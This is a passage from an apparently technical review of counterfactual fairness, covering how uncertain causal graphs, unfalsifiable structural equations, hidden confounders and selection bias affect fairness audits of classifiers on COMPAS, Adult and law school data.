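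Neither direction of the arrow between race and age is believable, because neither one determines the other. The two are probably correlated in COMPAS because the data cover only people who came into contact with the courts, and this kind of selection breaks one of the algorithm's assumptions. A careful analyst would reject both directions and so would not have to choose between 0.096 and −0.064. The range shows what can go wrong when people accept an algorithm's output without questioning it, and it probably overstates how uncertain an expert would be.

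Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. GES left two connections undirected in their version of the Adult data, including the one between gender and occupation, so up to four graphs were possible. They generated new data from two of these graphs, trained logistic regressions with various features left out, and measured how much more often the models recognised high earners of one gender than of the other.

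In the graph where gender affects occupation, leaving out weekly hours and marital status widened this gap by 0.15. In the graph where occupation affects gender, every omission tested narrowed it. The two graphs fit the data equally well, but a developer could reach different conclusions about whether dropping features makes a model fairer, depending on which one they used. Monjezi and colleagues argue that both directions can be valid, because jobs shape how society perceives gender. But if the column records the sex a person reported in a census, it's hard to see how their job could have caused it.

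In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) worked with a medical expert to draw a causal graph for 299 heart failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. The expert's graph has 27 connections, ignoring direction. Of these, the causal discovery algorithms PC and FCI each found 7, GES found 6, and LiNGAM found 10.

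Replacing the expert's graph with FCI's changed the estimated direct effect of gender on death from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These sign changes are weak evidence because the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39%.

In FCI's graph, only ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, still counted as a mediator. The method treated every other variable as a confounder, so associations that had counted as effects of gender no longer did. The expert's graph isn't a reliable standard either. It came from one expert and the medical literature, and it contains cycles, which these algorithms cannot represent. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

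### Auditing with many graphs at once

Valério and colleagues accept that the auditor won't know the graph and run the audit on many graphs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw new samples from the training data, with replacement, and run a discovery algorithm on each one.
2. List every graph compatible with the results and with any rules the auditor has set, such as "race comes before prior convictions".
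3. Fit linear equations to each graph and use them to calculate a counterfactual copy of every person in the test set.
4. Give the copies to the classifier and count how many predictions switch.

Each graph gives its own count, so the audit reports an average and a range.

The first test used 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A, equal to 0 or 1, and two features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers used only the features. The table shows the results for logistic regression with 100 resamples. The middle column is the share of negative predictions that would become positive if A changed from 0 to 1.

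| Rule set by the auditor | Average share that switch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| no arrow A → X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |
| no arrow A → X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

With no rules, the audit is nearly useless because the interval includes both a fair classifier and a very unfair one. If the auditor specifies only that A comes first, the audit shows serious unfairness. But if the auditor forbids the arrow from A to X₁, X₁ is no longer a descendant of A, and only 0.4% of negative predictions switch. The average shares for the other two classifiers fell similarly, from 0.595 to 0.003 and from 0.577 to 0.008.

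The classifier and the data are the same in every row. The last row has a narrow interval, so an auditor who forbade that arrow by mistake would clear the classifier with apparent confidence, and a company could forbid it deliberately to pass the audit.

Valério and colleagues suggest that if a new rule makes the graphs disagree more, the data may not support the rule. They measure this disagreement using entropy, which is 0 when every graph has the same arrows and close to 1 when most arrows appear in about half of the graphs. Forbidding A → X₁ raised the entropy of the whole graph from 0.37 with the timing rule to 0.54. But in the part that matters for the audit, which contains only A and its descendants, the entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.26. On the Adult data, a sensible rule about timing raised both entropies. Entropy therefore doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to which rules are true.

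The results on real data are more encouraging. For COMPAS, the audit placed race, age and sex before all other variables and allowed no arrows among those three, which removed the implausible arrow between race and age. The average share of predictions that switched rose, and the intervals narrowed. None of the classifiers used race as an input, but when the audit changed white defendants' race to Black, between 26.5% and 42.2% of predictions that a person would not reoffend switched, depending on the classifier.

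On the Adult data, the audit with no rules pointed to no discrimination by gender, but the result was very uncertain. After the researchers put age, sex, race and native country first in the causal order, the audit showed unfairness to women, with high confidence. These rules are hard to dispute and require far less knowledge than a full causal graph.

However, the intervals measure only the uncertainty about the graph. For one of the COMPAS classifiers, the average was 0.288 and the interval ran from 0.288 to 0.288. Even this narrow interval depends on the assumptions that there are no hidden confounders and that the equations are linear with an added error term. The researchers chose that form for the equations rather than getting it from the discovery algorithm.

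### A known graph leaves the equations open

Suppose we know the graph is A → X, with no confounders, and X is either 0 or 1. X could record whether a person owns their home. Among people with A = 0, 50% have X = 1, and among people with A = 1, 70% do. Even if we could run a perfect experiment and set each person's A at random, we would find the same 50% and 70%, because without confounders the experiment adds no information to the records.

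To make counterfactual copies, we need to know whose X would change if their A did. There are four kinds of people: those whose X is 0 whatever their A, those whose X is always 1, those whose X would rise from 0 to 1 if A did, and those whose X would fall from 1 to 0. Let q be the share whose X would fall. Under A = 0, the 0.5 with X = 1 are those whose X is always 1 and those whose X would fall, so the share whose X is always 1 is 0.5 − q. Under A = 1, the 0.7 with X = 1 are those whose X is always 1 and those whose X would rise, so the share whose X would rise is 0.7 − (0.5 − q) = 0.2 + q. The remaining 0.3 − q always have X = 0.

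No share can be negative, so q can range from 0 to 0.3. The total share whose X would change is q + (0.2 + q) = 0.2 + 2q, which can range from 20% to 80%.

| Kind of person | Fewest changes | Independent | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 whatever their A | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| X = 1 whatever their A | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| X rises from 0 to 1 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| X falls from 1 to 0 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
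| Total whose X changes | 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the middle column, a person's two possible values of X are assumed to be statistically independent, so q = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. All three columns give 50% under A = 0 and 70% under A = 1. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) derives the general formula for this range.

The choice of column changes the copies used in data augmentation. For a person with A = 0 and X = 0, the chance that their copy has X = 1 is 40% in the first column, 70% in the second and 100% in the third. The choice also changes the result of an audit. A predictor that repeats X would treat between 20% and 80% of people differently because of A, depending on the column.

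Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is ...", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. Once a model has passed the possible tests, they regard its remaining assumptions as conjecture, which researchers should revise if, for example, someone measures a previously hidden variable.

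With a continuous feature, the choice of equation can decide whether a predictor is fair at all. The augmentation example used the equation X = 2A + U for income, with U standard normal. Consider this alternative:

X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U.

When A = 0, income is U, as before. When A = 1, it is 2 − U instead of 2 + U. U has a standard normal distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so incomes in each group have the same distribution under both equations.

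A borrower with A = 0 and an income of 0.5 has a copy with an income of 2.5 under the first equation and 1.5 under the second. The predictor X − 2A + 1, which was counterfactually fair in that example, gives the borrower and the first copy 1.5 but the second copy only 0.5. It is therefore perfectly fair if the first equation is true and unfair to almost everyone if the second is, and no data on A, income and repayment could show which is true.

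De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, makes the same point with a simulated drug trial. A patient called Alice takes a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5 afterwards. Two equations fit the trial equally well, but a dose of 6 would have given her a score of about 6.9 under the first and about 12.6 under the second. The first equation keeps each patient's rank among the others the same on both doses, while the second reverses the ranks, so that the patients who do worst on one dose do best on the other. De Lara calls the choice between the equations "arbitrary and unfalsifiable".

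Every equation that adds an error term to the effect of A assumes that people would keep their rank within their group if A were different. Fair Add, the law school predictor built on residuals, relies on this assumption, and so do the audits by Valério and colleagues. It's often a reasonable guess, because skills that help people earn more in one group probably help in the other. But it can fail if managers reward assertive men and penalise assertive women, because the men with the best performance reviews might have had some of the worst if they had been women.

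There are also many possibilities between the two extremes. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proves that models can agree on all the observable data and still give different counterfactual predictions, because they differ in how strongly a person's outcomes in the two worlds are related. In the income example, let ρ be the correlation between a person's income under A = 0 and under A = 1, and suppose the two incomes are jointly normal. The expected income of the borrower's copy is then 2 + 0.5ρ, which is 2.5 when ρ = 1, 2 when ρ = 0 and 1.5 when ρ = −1. Researchers can't estimate ρ directly because they never observe both incomes for the same person.

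### Can anything narrow the range?

Some researchers would rather give up on claims about individuals. De Lara mentions the statistician Philip Dawid, who called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted to limit causal analysis to the effects of interventions. Experiments can settle some counterfactual questions without structural equations, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) examines how to identify them. In the example with X equal to 0 or 1, an experiment establishes that A raises the average of X by 20 percentage points.

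A fairness criterion based on averages would avoid the problem, but opposite effects on different people can cancel out in the average. One could rule this out by assuming that everyone is affected in about the same way, but Kusner and colleagues point out that this assumption is "a counterfactual claim in disguise". It amounts to choosing the first column of the table.

Measuring more about people is a more promising approach. Suppose half the population has some trait B, which A does not affect and which is equally common in both groups. Everyone with B has X = 1 whatever their A. Among people without B, nobody has X = 1 under A = 0 and 40% do under A = 1. The overall rates are still 50% and 70%, but now we know that changing A would change X for nobody with B and for 40% of the others, which is exactly 20% of the population.

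Measuring B could also have given the opposite result. Among people with B, the rate of X = 1 could be 100% under A = 0 and 40% under A = 1, and among people without B it could be 0% and 100%. The overall rates would still be 50% and 70%, but X would change for exactly 80% of people. Gresele and colleagues show that the range can shrink even when the information about B comes from a separate study that never recorded A. Counterfactual models therefore have some empirical content, because later measurements can refute them. But the example works because B leaves very little of the variation in X unexplained, which is rare for traits such as income or exam results.

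The remaining option is to make assumptions about the causal model. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *CAFE* that if every variable is observed and every equation adds an independent error term, the data and the graph together determine each person's counterfactual outcome. Several graphs may still fit the data, so their prediction tool, also called CAFE, returns a probability distribution over outcomes, giving more weight to more plausible graphs. When two graphs fit perfectly, the weights also depend on how plausible the researchers considered each kind of model before seeing any data.

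### Causal Cards

If data cannot settle the model, an auditor can at least record how far a verdict depends on it. Zanna and colleagues propose a document for this called a Causal Card, modelled on the Model Cards that developers use to describe what a machine learning model is for and where it fails. The card goes with a fairness assessment when it passes from the analysts to the managers or regulators who will act on it. It has six parts, which Zanna and colleagues fill in for their comparison of three algorithms on the Adult data. In shortened form:

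| Part of the card | Entry for the Adult data |
|---|---|
| Decision and fairness claim | Whether race, sex, age or marital status has a causal path to salary |
| Causal models considered | The graphs from PC, GES and FCI |
| Assumptions and omissions | Only fully directed paths count; the data leave out discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education |
| Stability | PC and GES find a path from sex; GES finds none from race; FCI leaves most paths unresolved |
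| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive or unresolved |
| Response | Make no firm claim about a discriminatory path without further evidence |

The status applies to a single claim and can be "stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved". The same set of graphs might give stable support for a path from sex but leave a path from race unresolved. The decision about what to do is separate because an institution may have to act before the evidence is clear. A bank might keep using a model while it monitors the results, but that decision doesn't make the claim about fairness any more certain. The bank also can't call the model fair just because it found no unfairness in one graph.

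Such a card would have been useful in the simulated audit, where forbidding one arrow cut the share of switched predictions from 58% to 0.4%, because a reader could have seen that rule and asked for the reasons behind it. But Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards as intended, and they offer no general rule for deciding which alternative models are plausible enough to include. A company could compare five graphs that all omit the unfavorable arrow and describe its result as stable. The card is supposed to include the reasons for excluding a model, so a critic could at least challenge those.

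The card lists assumptions about the structure of the graph, confounding, measurement and which paths are acceptable, but not about the form of the structural equations. The listed assumptions are enough for a claim about whether a path exists. A claim that a predictor is counterfactually fair also needs an assumption about the equations, for example that people would keep their rank if A changed. Even if all three algorithms agreed on every arrow, they would not have tested that assumption.

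## What happens to fairness when the causal model is wrong?

How much an untestable assumption about the causal model matters depends on how much the predictions change if it is wrong. This varies with the type of mistake. An arrow can be wrong, a common cause can be missing, or the people in the data can differ from the population the model describes.

### A reversed or missing arrow

The salary example from Ma and colleagues shows what a wrong arrow can do. Race (A) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the equations for education (X₁), salary (Y) and type of car (X₂) are

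X₁ = A + U + e₁, Y = X₁ + e₂ and X₂ = Y + e₃.

U is a background factor, such as where the person lives, and the errors have a standard normal distribution. With the correct graph, the fairness penalty for a linear predictor is |W₁ + W₂ + W₃|, where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weights on education, the car and race.

If the modeller sees that people with expensive cars tend to have high salaries, they may draw the arrow backwards, from car to salary. In this graph race has no effect on the car, so the penalty becomes |W₁ + W₃|. The penalty no longer includes W₂, so training can give the car whatever weight most improves accuracy. If the modeller instead leaves out the arrow from race to education, the penalty becomes |W₃|, which only stops the model from using race directly, as fairness through unawareness does.

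The equations show how much unfairness remains with each mistake in the causal model. The table gives the least-squares predictor when the penalty is strong enough to hold the penalized expression at zero.

| Graph | Penalty | Fitted predictor | True shift | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | \|W₁ + W₂ + W₃\| | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ − A + 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| arrow to car reversed | \|W₁ + W₃\| | 0.44X₁ + 0.56X₂ − 0.44A + 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
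| arrow to education missing | \|W₃\| | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 1 | 0.50 |

The last predictor is the same as an ordinary regression with no penalty. Yet the penalty is zero in every row, so the modeller would think all three predictors were perfectly fair. Accuracy would mislead them too, because the error is smallest with the worst graph.

Ma and colleagues tested both mistakes on simulated data to argue for a method that needs no causal model in advance. The attribute A had four values, held by 50%, 40%, 5% and 5% of people, and it affected X₁ much more in the two small groups. One predictor used only estimated background variables and features that the graph listed as non-descendants, and the other used a fairness penalty. The researchers measured unfairness as the distance between the distributions of predictions under different values of A, which is zero for a fair predictor.

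| Predictor | Graph | RMSE | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background variables and non-descendants | true | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| Background variables and non-descendants | arrow reversed | 1.30 | 3.79 |
| Penalty | true | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Penalty | arrow reversed | 1.29 | 3.84 |

As in the calculation, the wrong graph gave slightly more accurate and less fair predictions. But unfairness was far above zero even with the true graph, so the reversed arrow caused only a small part of it. Most of the rest probably came from imperfect estimates of the background variables.

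The missing arrow increased unfairness more for a small group than for a large one. For the first predictor, unfairness between the two largest groups rose from 1.10 to 1.24, while unfairness between the largest group and one of the small groups rose from 2.55 to 3.62.

Random errors in individual copies can matter less than errors in the graph. In the earlier augmentation example, where X = 2A + U, copies that were all wrong by 1 in the same direction led to a shift of 1.2. If the copies are instead right on average but each contains random noise with a variance of 1, least squares on the augmented data gives Ŷ = 0.67(X − 2A) + 1. The noise makes this predictor less accurate, but its shift is zero.

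*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Conformal prediction gives a set of likely answers instead of a single one. When the researchers added random noise to the counterfactual copies of biographies, their method still gave fairer sets than ordinary conformal prediction at every noise level tested.

### A hidden common cause of two features

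A causal graph can have every arrow right and still leave out a confounder. For example, a law student's college grades (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT) might both depend on how much time they had to study, which the survey does not record. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, calculate how unfair such a confounder could make a supposedly fair predictor. The data usually fit many strengths of confounding equally well, so the researchers can't estimate the true one. They fix a strength, find the largest unfairness it could cause, and repeat the calculation for other strengths.

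For the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, the method works like this:

1. Fit a working model in which race affects GPA, race and GPA both affect LSAT, and the two error terms are independent. Train a predictor of first-year grades on the residuals.
2. Fit a second model with the same arrows, but fix the correlation between the error terms at some value p.
3. Use the second model to calculate the GPA and LSAT each student would have had if their race had been different.
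4. Convert these scores into residuals using the working model, and give them to the predictor.
5. Take the squared difference between the new prediction and the original one, and average it over all students.

An analyst can raise p until the unfairness becomes unacceptable, then ask experts whether such a strong confounder is plausible. Three or more features involve several correlations, so an algorithm searches within a chosen limit for the combination that produces the most unfairness.

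On the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The pattern was similar in the second test, which used the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, again with race as the attribute.

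In both tests, the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary regressions, one with race as an input and one without. However, Kilbertus and colleagues scored the regressions differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, so the comparison doesn't show how much the regressions' predictions would change if a person's race were different.

There is also a reason to expect little harm from this kind of confounder. Suppose that, in convenient units,

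GPA = A + e₁ and LSAT = GPA + A + e₂,

where both errors have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A regression that ignores the correlation gives LSAT a weight of 1.5 on GPA and 0.5 on race, when both should be 1. But if a student's race changed from 0 to 1, their GPA would rise by 1 and their LSAT by 2, and the wrong equation also predicts a rise of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The student's residuals stay the same, so a predictor based on them is still fair. The confounder affects how the two scores are related, but it doesn't change the total effect of race on either.

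Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a slightly misspecified model and the final rise from numerical instability. If so, the confounder may account for little of the unfairness they measured. The wrong equation would matter more to someone who accepts the effect of race through GPA but rejects its direct effect on LSAT, because it splits the total effect into 1.5 and 0.5 when the true split is 1 and 1.

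### A hidden common cause of the attribute and a feature

A confounder does more harm if it is linked to the protected attribute. Take X = 2A + U again, but suppose a hidden factor makes U 1 higher on average among people with A = 1. The group averages of X then differ by 3, and a modeller who ignores the hidden factor will conclude that A raises X by 3. If Y is X plus noise and the groups are the same size, predicting Y from the residuals gives Ŷ = X − 3A + 1.5. But changing a person's A from 0 to 1 would raise their X by only 2, so their prediction would fall by 1.

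*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for unobserved confounders between the attribute and the outcome, a mediator or another observed feature. It bounds the attribute's direct and indirect effects, and the "spurious" effect, which is the part of the gap between groups that comes from common causes. These measures are path-specific, so the results do not directly concern counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it.

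The user chooses a number Γ that limits the strength of confounding, with 1 meaning no confounding. Suppose the hidden factor is unstable housing, the two groups are the same size, and Γ is 2. Unstable housing can then be at most a third more or less common in a group than it would be if people were assigned to groups at random. For each Γ, the method finds the largest and smallest effects compatible with the data. It can also train a model to keep the worst-case effect close to zero.

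In one simulation, the average bounds on the direct effect over five runs were 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary model, 0.05 to 0.06 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no confounding, and 0.00 to 0.01 for the robust model. The bounds for the model that assumed no confounding had a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is uncertain whether it did worse than the robust model. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in that survey, so these results cannot confirm that the robust model's predictions are fair.

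In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) set no limit on how strong the confounding might be, so their method can be used when nobody knows its strength. They audited COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, by sampling many combinations of hidden variables and equations that fit the data. They then reported the range that contained 95% of the results.

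For race, combining a discovery algorithm with some background rules produced a graph with no path of arrows from race to the COMPAS score, where only hidden common causes connect the two. Under this graph, COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair by race, even though Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap is unfair anyway. If the graph had an arrow from race to prior convictions, some of the gap could count as an effect of race. Valério and colleagues allowed such arrows and found that changing race often changed the predictions of models trained on COMPAS data.

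The effect of sex on the score depended on the defendant's record. The table shows how much more likely a woman would have been to get a high score if she had been a man.

| Charge | Prior convictions | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| misdemeanour | two or fewer | +8 to +47 |
| felony | two or fewer | −6 to +31 |
| felony | more than two | −41 to −2 |

In the middle row, even the direction is unknown. Much of the width of these ranges comes from what the data cannot determine, so collecting more records of the same kind would not remove that part.

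Allowing for confounding can also strengthen a finding of unfairness. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit that repeats its calculation for a range of confounding strengths. In one case, the verdict of non-compliance held even with the strongest confounding tested, because the lower bound on the unfair effect was about 0.21 and the limit for compliance was 0.05.

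### Errors in the data themselves

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examine three problems with data that can make a fairness audit uninformative:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real one, as when a company uses performance reviews to measure the quality of its employees.
- Some people may be missing. A bank knows who repaid only among the applicants it lent to.
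- The organisation's other policies may affect outcomes. If the bank charges one group higher interest, that group will find it harder to repay.

The user sets a limit on how serious each problem could be, and the method calculates the range of values a fairness measure could take. Of the realistic benchmark datasets that Fawkes and colleagues reviewed, 85% had the second problem, selection bias.

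Most of their experiments concern group measures such as equalised odds, which requires error rates to match across groups. They trained a model on the Adult data to satisfy equalised odds. If up to 5% of the recorded outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing from the data, the model's true violation could be as large as the measure allows. Demographic parity was less affected because it doesn't depend on recorded outcomes.

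One experiment measures counterfactual fairness by the share of people whose prediction would change if their protected attribute A changed. The possible error in this measure grows in proportion to the share of people missing from the data. For example, if an audit finds nobody affected but 5% of the population is missing, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. This range assumes that the audit is correct for the recorded people, but leaving people out of the data may also make the recorded people's counterfactual copies wrong.

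### Treating group membership as a lottery

In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) object to two assumptions that most causal fairness methods share. The first is ancestral closure, which means that the protected attribute has no observed cause and shares no hidden cause with another variable. The second is that the background variables are independent of one another.

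Together, the two assumptions imply ignorability. Let X(a) denote the features a person would have if their attribute were a. Ignorability requires X(a) to be independent of the person's actual attribute A, for every a. Under ignorability, if the men in the data had been women, their features would have had the same distribution as those of the actual women.

Ignorability holds in a randomised trial because a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the untreated patients would, on average, have responded to it as the treated ones did. Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability as an approximation for sex at birth in a whole population, but not for race, because a child's race is correlated with family income, education and neighbourhood.

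Even for sex, ignorability can fail when the data contain only applicants. In the law school data, ignorability implies that every man who applied would still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied if he had been born a woman, and that the men's scores would then have matched those of the actual women. In the 1950s, many of these men would never have reached college if they had been born women.

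Suppose that aptitude for law, U, has a standard normal distribution in both sexes, but society discourages women from legal careers. Men apply if their U is above 0, and women only if theirs is above 1. The average U among applicants is then 0.80 for men and 1.53 for women. Suppose also that the entrance exam measures U perfectly and sex has no effect on the score.

A modeller who treats sex as randomised will conclude that being a woman raises a person's score by 0.73. Subtracting each group's average to remove this supposed advantage leaves a woman who scored 2 with a residual of 0.47 and a man who scored 2 with a residual of 1.20. The predictor therefore treats her the same as a man who scored 1.27, although she is as able as the man who scored 2. Had she been a man, she would still have scored 2, but her residual would have been 1.20, so the predictor is unfair to her by the counterfactual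 criterion it was built to meet.

The error can reverse the direction of an effect. If a biased exam took 0.5 off every woman's score, female applicants would average 1.03, still 0.23 above the men. The modeller would conclude that being a woman raises exam scores and lower women's predictions further.

Fawkes and colleagues give a similar example about disability. Someone who does well at college despite a disability that halves their working hours is probably exceptional, and probably would have been without it. But the standard model's copy of this person looks like an average applicant without the disability, so a predictor that is fair under the model treats them as average.

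Selection into the sample doesn't always harm ordinary prediction. If grades depend on exam scores in the same way for everyone, a model that predicts grades from scores alone would also work for people who never applied. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes this result for selection that depends only on the attribute and the model's features. A model can therefore predict well outside the sample even when the counterfactual copies made from the same data are wrong.

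Fawkes and colleagues prove that, even if ignorability fails, a predictor that is fair under the standard approach's model satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data. They argue that it offers no further causal guarantee. In the law example, the school would be equalising two groups of applicants when one is, on average, more able. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) also proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley example when there is no confounding.

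The copies could be defended by interpreting them differently. They might describe only people who would have applied whatever their sex, but nobody can tell who those people are. Or they might describe the same applicant with a different sex at the moment of application. GPA and LSAT come before that moment and should stay the same, so attribute flipping would produce the correct copy.

### What more data can reveal

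In the salary example, we could detect the reversed arrow with enough records. If cars affected salaries and not the other way round, race and car type would be unrelated, but in the data X₂ differs by 1 on average between the groups. The same check works for any feature that the model lists as a non-descendant of A, because such a feature should be independent of A in the data if ancestral closure holds and the background variables are independent.

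More records also make a missing arrow easier to find. Suppose the effect of race on education is 1, as before, and U has a variance of 1. If the data cover 100 people, 10 of them from the minority, the difference in average education between the groups has a standard error of 0.47, so the effect could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.05.

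The confounder between GPA and LSAT is harder to detect. Weights of 1 and 1 with an error correlation of 0.5 imply the same distribution of records as weights of 1.5 and 0.5 with independent errors, so even data on a million students would not show which is right. Kilbertus and colleagues mention an exception. If the equations are linear and we already know that race has no direct effect on LSAT, the regression's weight on race should be zero, and any other value indicates the confounder. Otherwise the law school would need to record the confounder itself, such as time spent studying.

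More applicants would not help with selection either, because the averages would still be 0.80 and 1.53. Comparing the applicants with the whole population can help. In the example, 50% of men and 16% of women apply, so women are 0.32 times as likely to apply as men. If ignorability held among applicants, every woman's chance of applying would be 0.32 times the chance she would have had as a man, so it could not exceed 0.32. But women with U above 1 are certain to apply, so the assumption is false.

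Fawkes and colleagues apply this test to the Adult data. About 33% of the people in the dataset are women, compared with 51% of the US population at the time, which gives a limit of 0.475. The dataset includes everyone in the census records who meets certain rules, such as working more than zero hours, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. Therefore, no model that makes the two standard assumptions can give correct counterfactual copies by sex for this dataset. Fawkes and colleagues point out that this undermines the Adult experiments by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa. A dataset that passes the test could still violate the assumptions.

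A failed check may not show what is wrong with the causal model. If race is correlated with a feature that was assumed not to descend from it, the cause could be a missing arrow, a confounder or selection. The feature should change in the counterfactual copy if an arrow is missing, but stay the same if the whole correlation comes from a confounder or selection. More records would make the estimate of the correlation more precise, but they might not show which of these produced it.

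## What can be done when the graph is only partly known?

Several causal models may still fit after a modeller has run all the available checks. Some methods can be used even then. Depending on the method, the modeller must supply anything from a short list of complete models to a rough sorting of the variables into groups. Methods that need less input generally give weaker guarantees about individuals, and most of them produce no counterfactual copies.

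### One predictor for several models

Suppose experts agree that A raises income but disagree about whether it adds 1 or 2. A predictor that is exactly fair under both models must give the same prediction to someone with A = 0 and income x, someone with A = 1 and income x + 1, and someone with A = 1 and income x + 2. Two people with A = 1 whose incomes differ by 1 must therefore get the same prediction, so predictions cannot rise with income. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) point out in *When Worlds Collide* that every extra model adds such constraints, until only constant predictions satisfy them all.

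They therefore relax the criterion. A predictor f has (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness if, for every record and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(|f(X(a), a) − f(X(a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability that the prediction changes by more than ε is at most δ. If the record determines U exactly, δ is not needed, and setting ε to zero gives the original definition.

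To train such a predictor, Russell and colleagues make a copy of each person under each candidate model. For model j, the penalty for one person is

max{0, |f(Xⱼ(a), a) − f(Xⱼ(a′), a′)| − ε},

which is zero as long as the two predictions are within ε of each other. Training minimises the average prediction error plus λ times the penalties, averaged over people and summed over the models. The researchers try several values of λ and keep the smallest one that meets the fairness condition.

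In the income example, a linear predictor wX + vA + c shifts by w + v under the first model and by 2w + v under the second. The shifts differ by w, and both must lie between −ε and ε, so w cannot exceed 2ε. Suppose the true effect is 2, repayment equals income plus noise, and ε is 0.25. The most accurate predictor allowed is 0.5X − 0.75A + 0.875, which shifts by −0.25 under the first model and 0.25 under the second. If everyone agreed that the effect was 2, the same ε would allow a weight of 1 on income.

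Another option is to give each model a probability and average the fair predictors. Russell and colleagues reject this because the average could be very unfair to someone under every model considered, and because a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

They tested the method on the law school survey, using the two models behind Fair K and Fair Add and comparing only Black and white students. As they lowered ε, the predictor became fairer and less accurate. On COMPAS, they used two models with hidden variables for juvenile and adult criminality that differ in a set of extra arrows. A linear classifier and a neural network clearly beat a constant prediction at small values of δ, and approached the accuracy of unconstrained classifiers as ε grew.

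The guarantee is loose at some of these settings. With δ = 0.5, a prediction can change by more than ε half the time, and the researchers required the condition to hold for only 95% of people.

A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that somebody still has to supply a list of fully specified models. Russell and colleagues replied that experts or discovery algorithms such as PC and FCI could supply it. The reviewer answered that even an algorithm that finds a single graph does not provide the graph's equations or the distribution of its background variables. Another reviewer wanted tests with many more models, because the copies depend heavily on how the modeller represents the hidden variables.

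The audit by Valério and colleagues partly answers the objection because it derives its list of models from the data, although it still assumes linear equations. The list can also be long. On COMPAS, it contained 29 distinct partially directed graphs even after the researchers added background rules. If the effect of race varies widely across those models, a predictor that has to be nearly fair under all of them can make little use of its features.

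Both methods do produce counterfactual copies, but each person gets one copy per model, and the data may not show which is right.

### Features that are safe in every candidate graph

A modeller who has only a partially directed graph can still apply Lemma 1 from Kusner and colleagues, which permits any predictor that uses no descendants of A. The difficulty is that a feature may be a descendant in some of the candidate graphs and not in others. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort features into three kinds:

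- A definite descendant descends from A in every candidate graph.
- A definite non-descendant does not descend from A in any of them.
- A possible descendant descends from A in some graphs but not in others.

Suppose education and neighbourhood both affect income. Each is connected to A by an undirected line, and no line connects them to each other. The two lines cannot both point into A, because A would then be a collider, which would have been detected from the data. So A must affect at least one of them, and through it, income. Education and neighbourhood are only possible descendants of A, but income is a definite one, even though no path from A to income is fully directed.

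Zuo, Liu and colleagues prove a general rule for making these distinctions and give an algorithm that applies it without listing every candidate graph.

The third category disappears if nothing in the graph causes A. Sex at birth, for example, cannot be an effect of education or salary. Every line at A must then point outwards, so education and neighbourhood become definite descendants. If A affects B and an undirected line joins B to W, then W is a descendant too. This is already clear if A and W are directly connected. If they are not, an arrow from W to B would make B a collider, which would have shown up in the data, so the arrow must run from B to W. The same reasoning applies along the rest of the graph, so every feature is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant.

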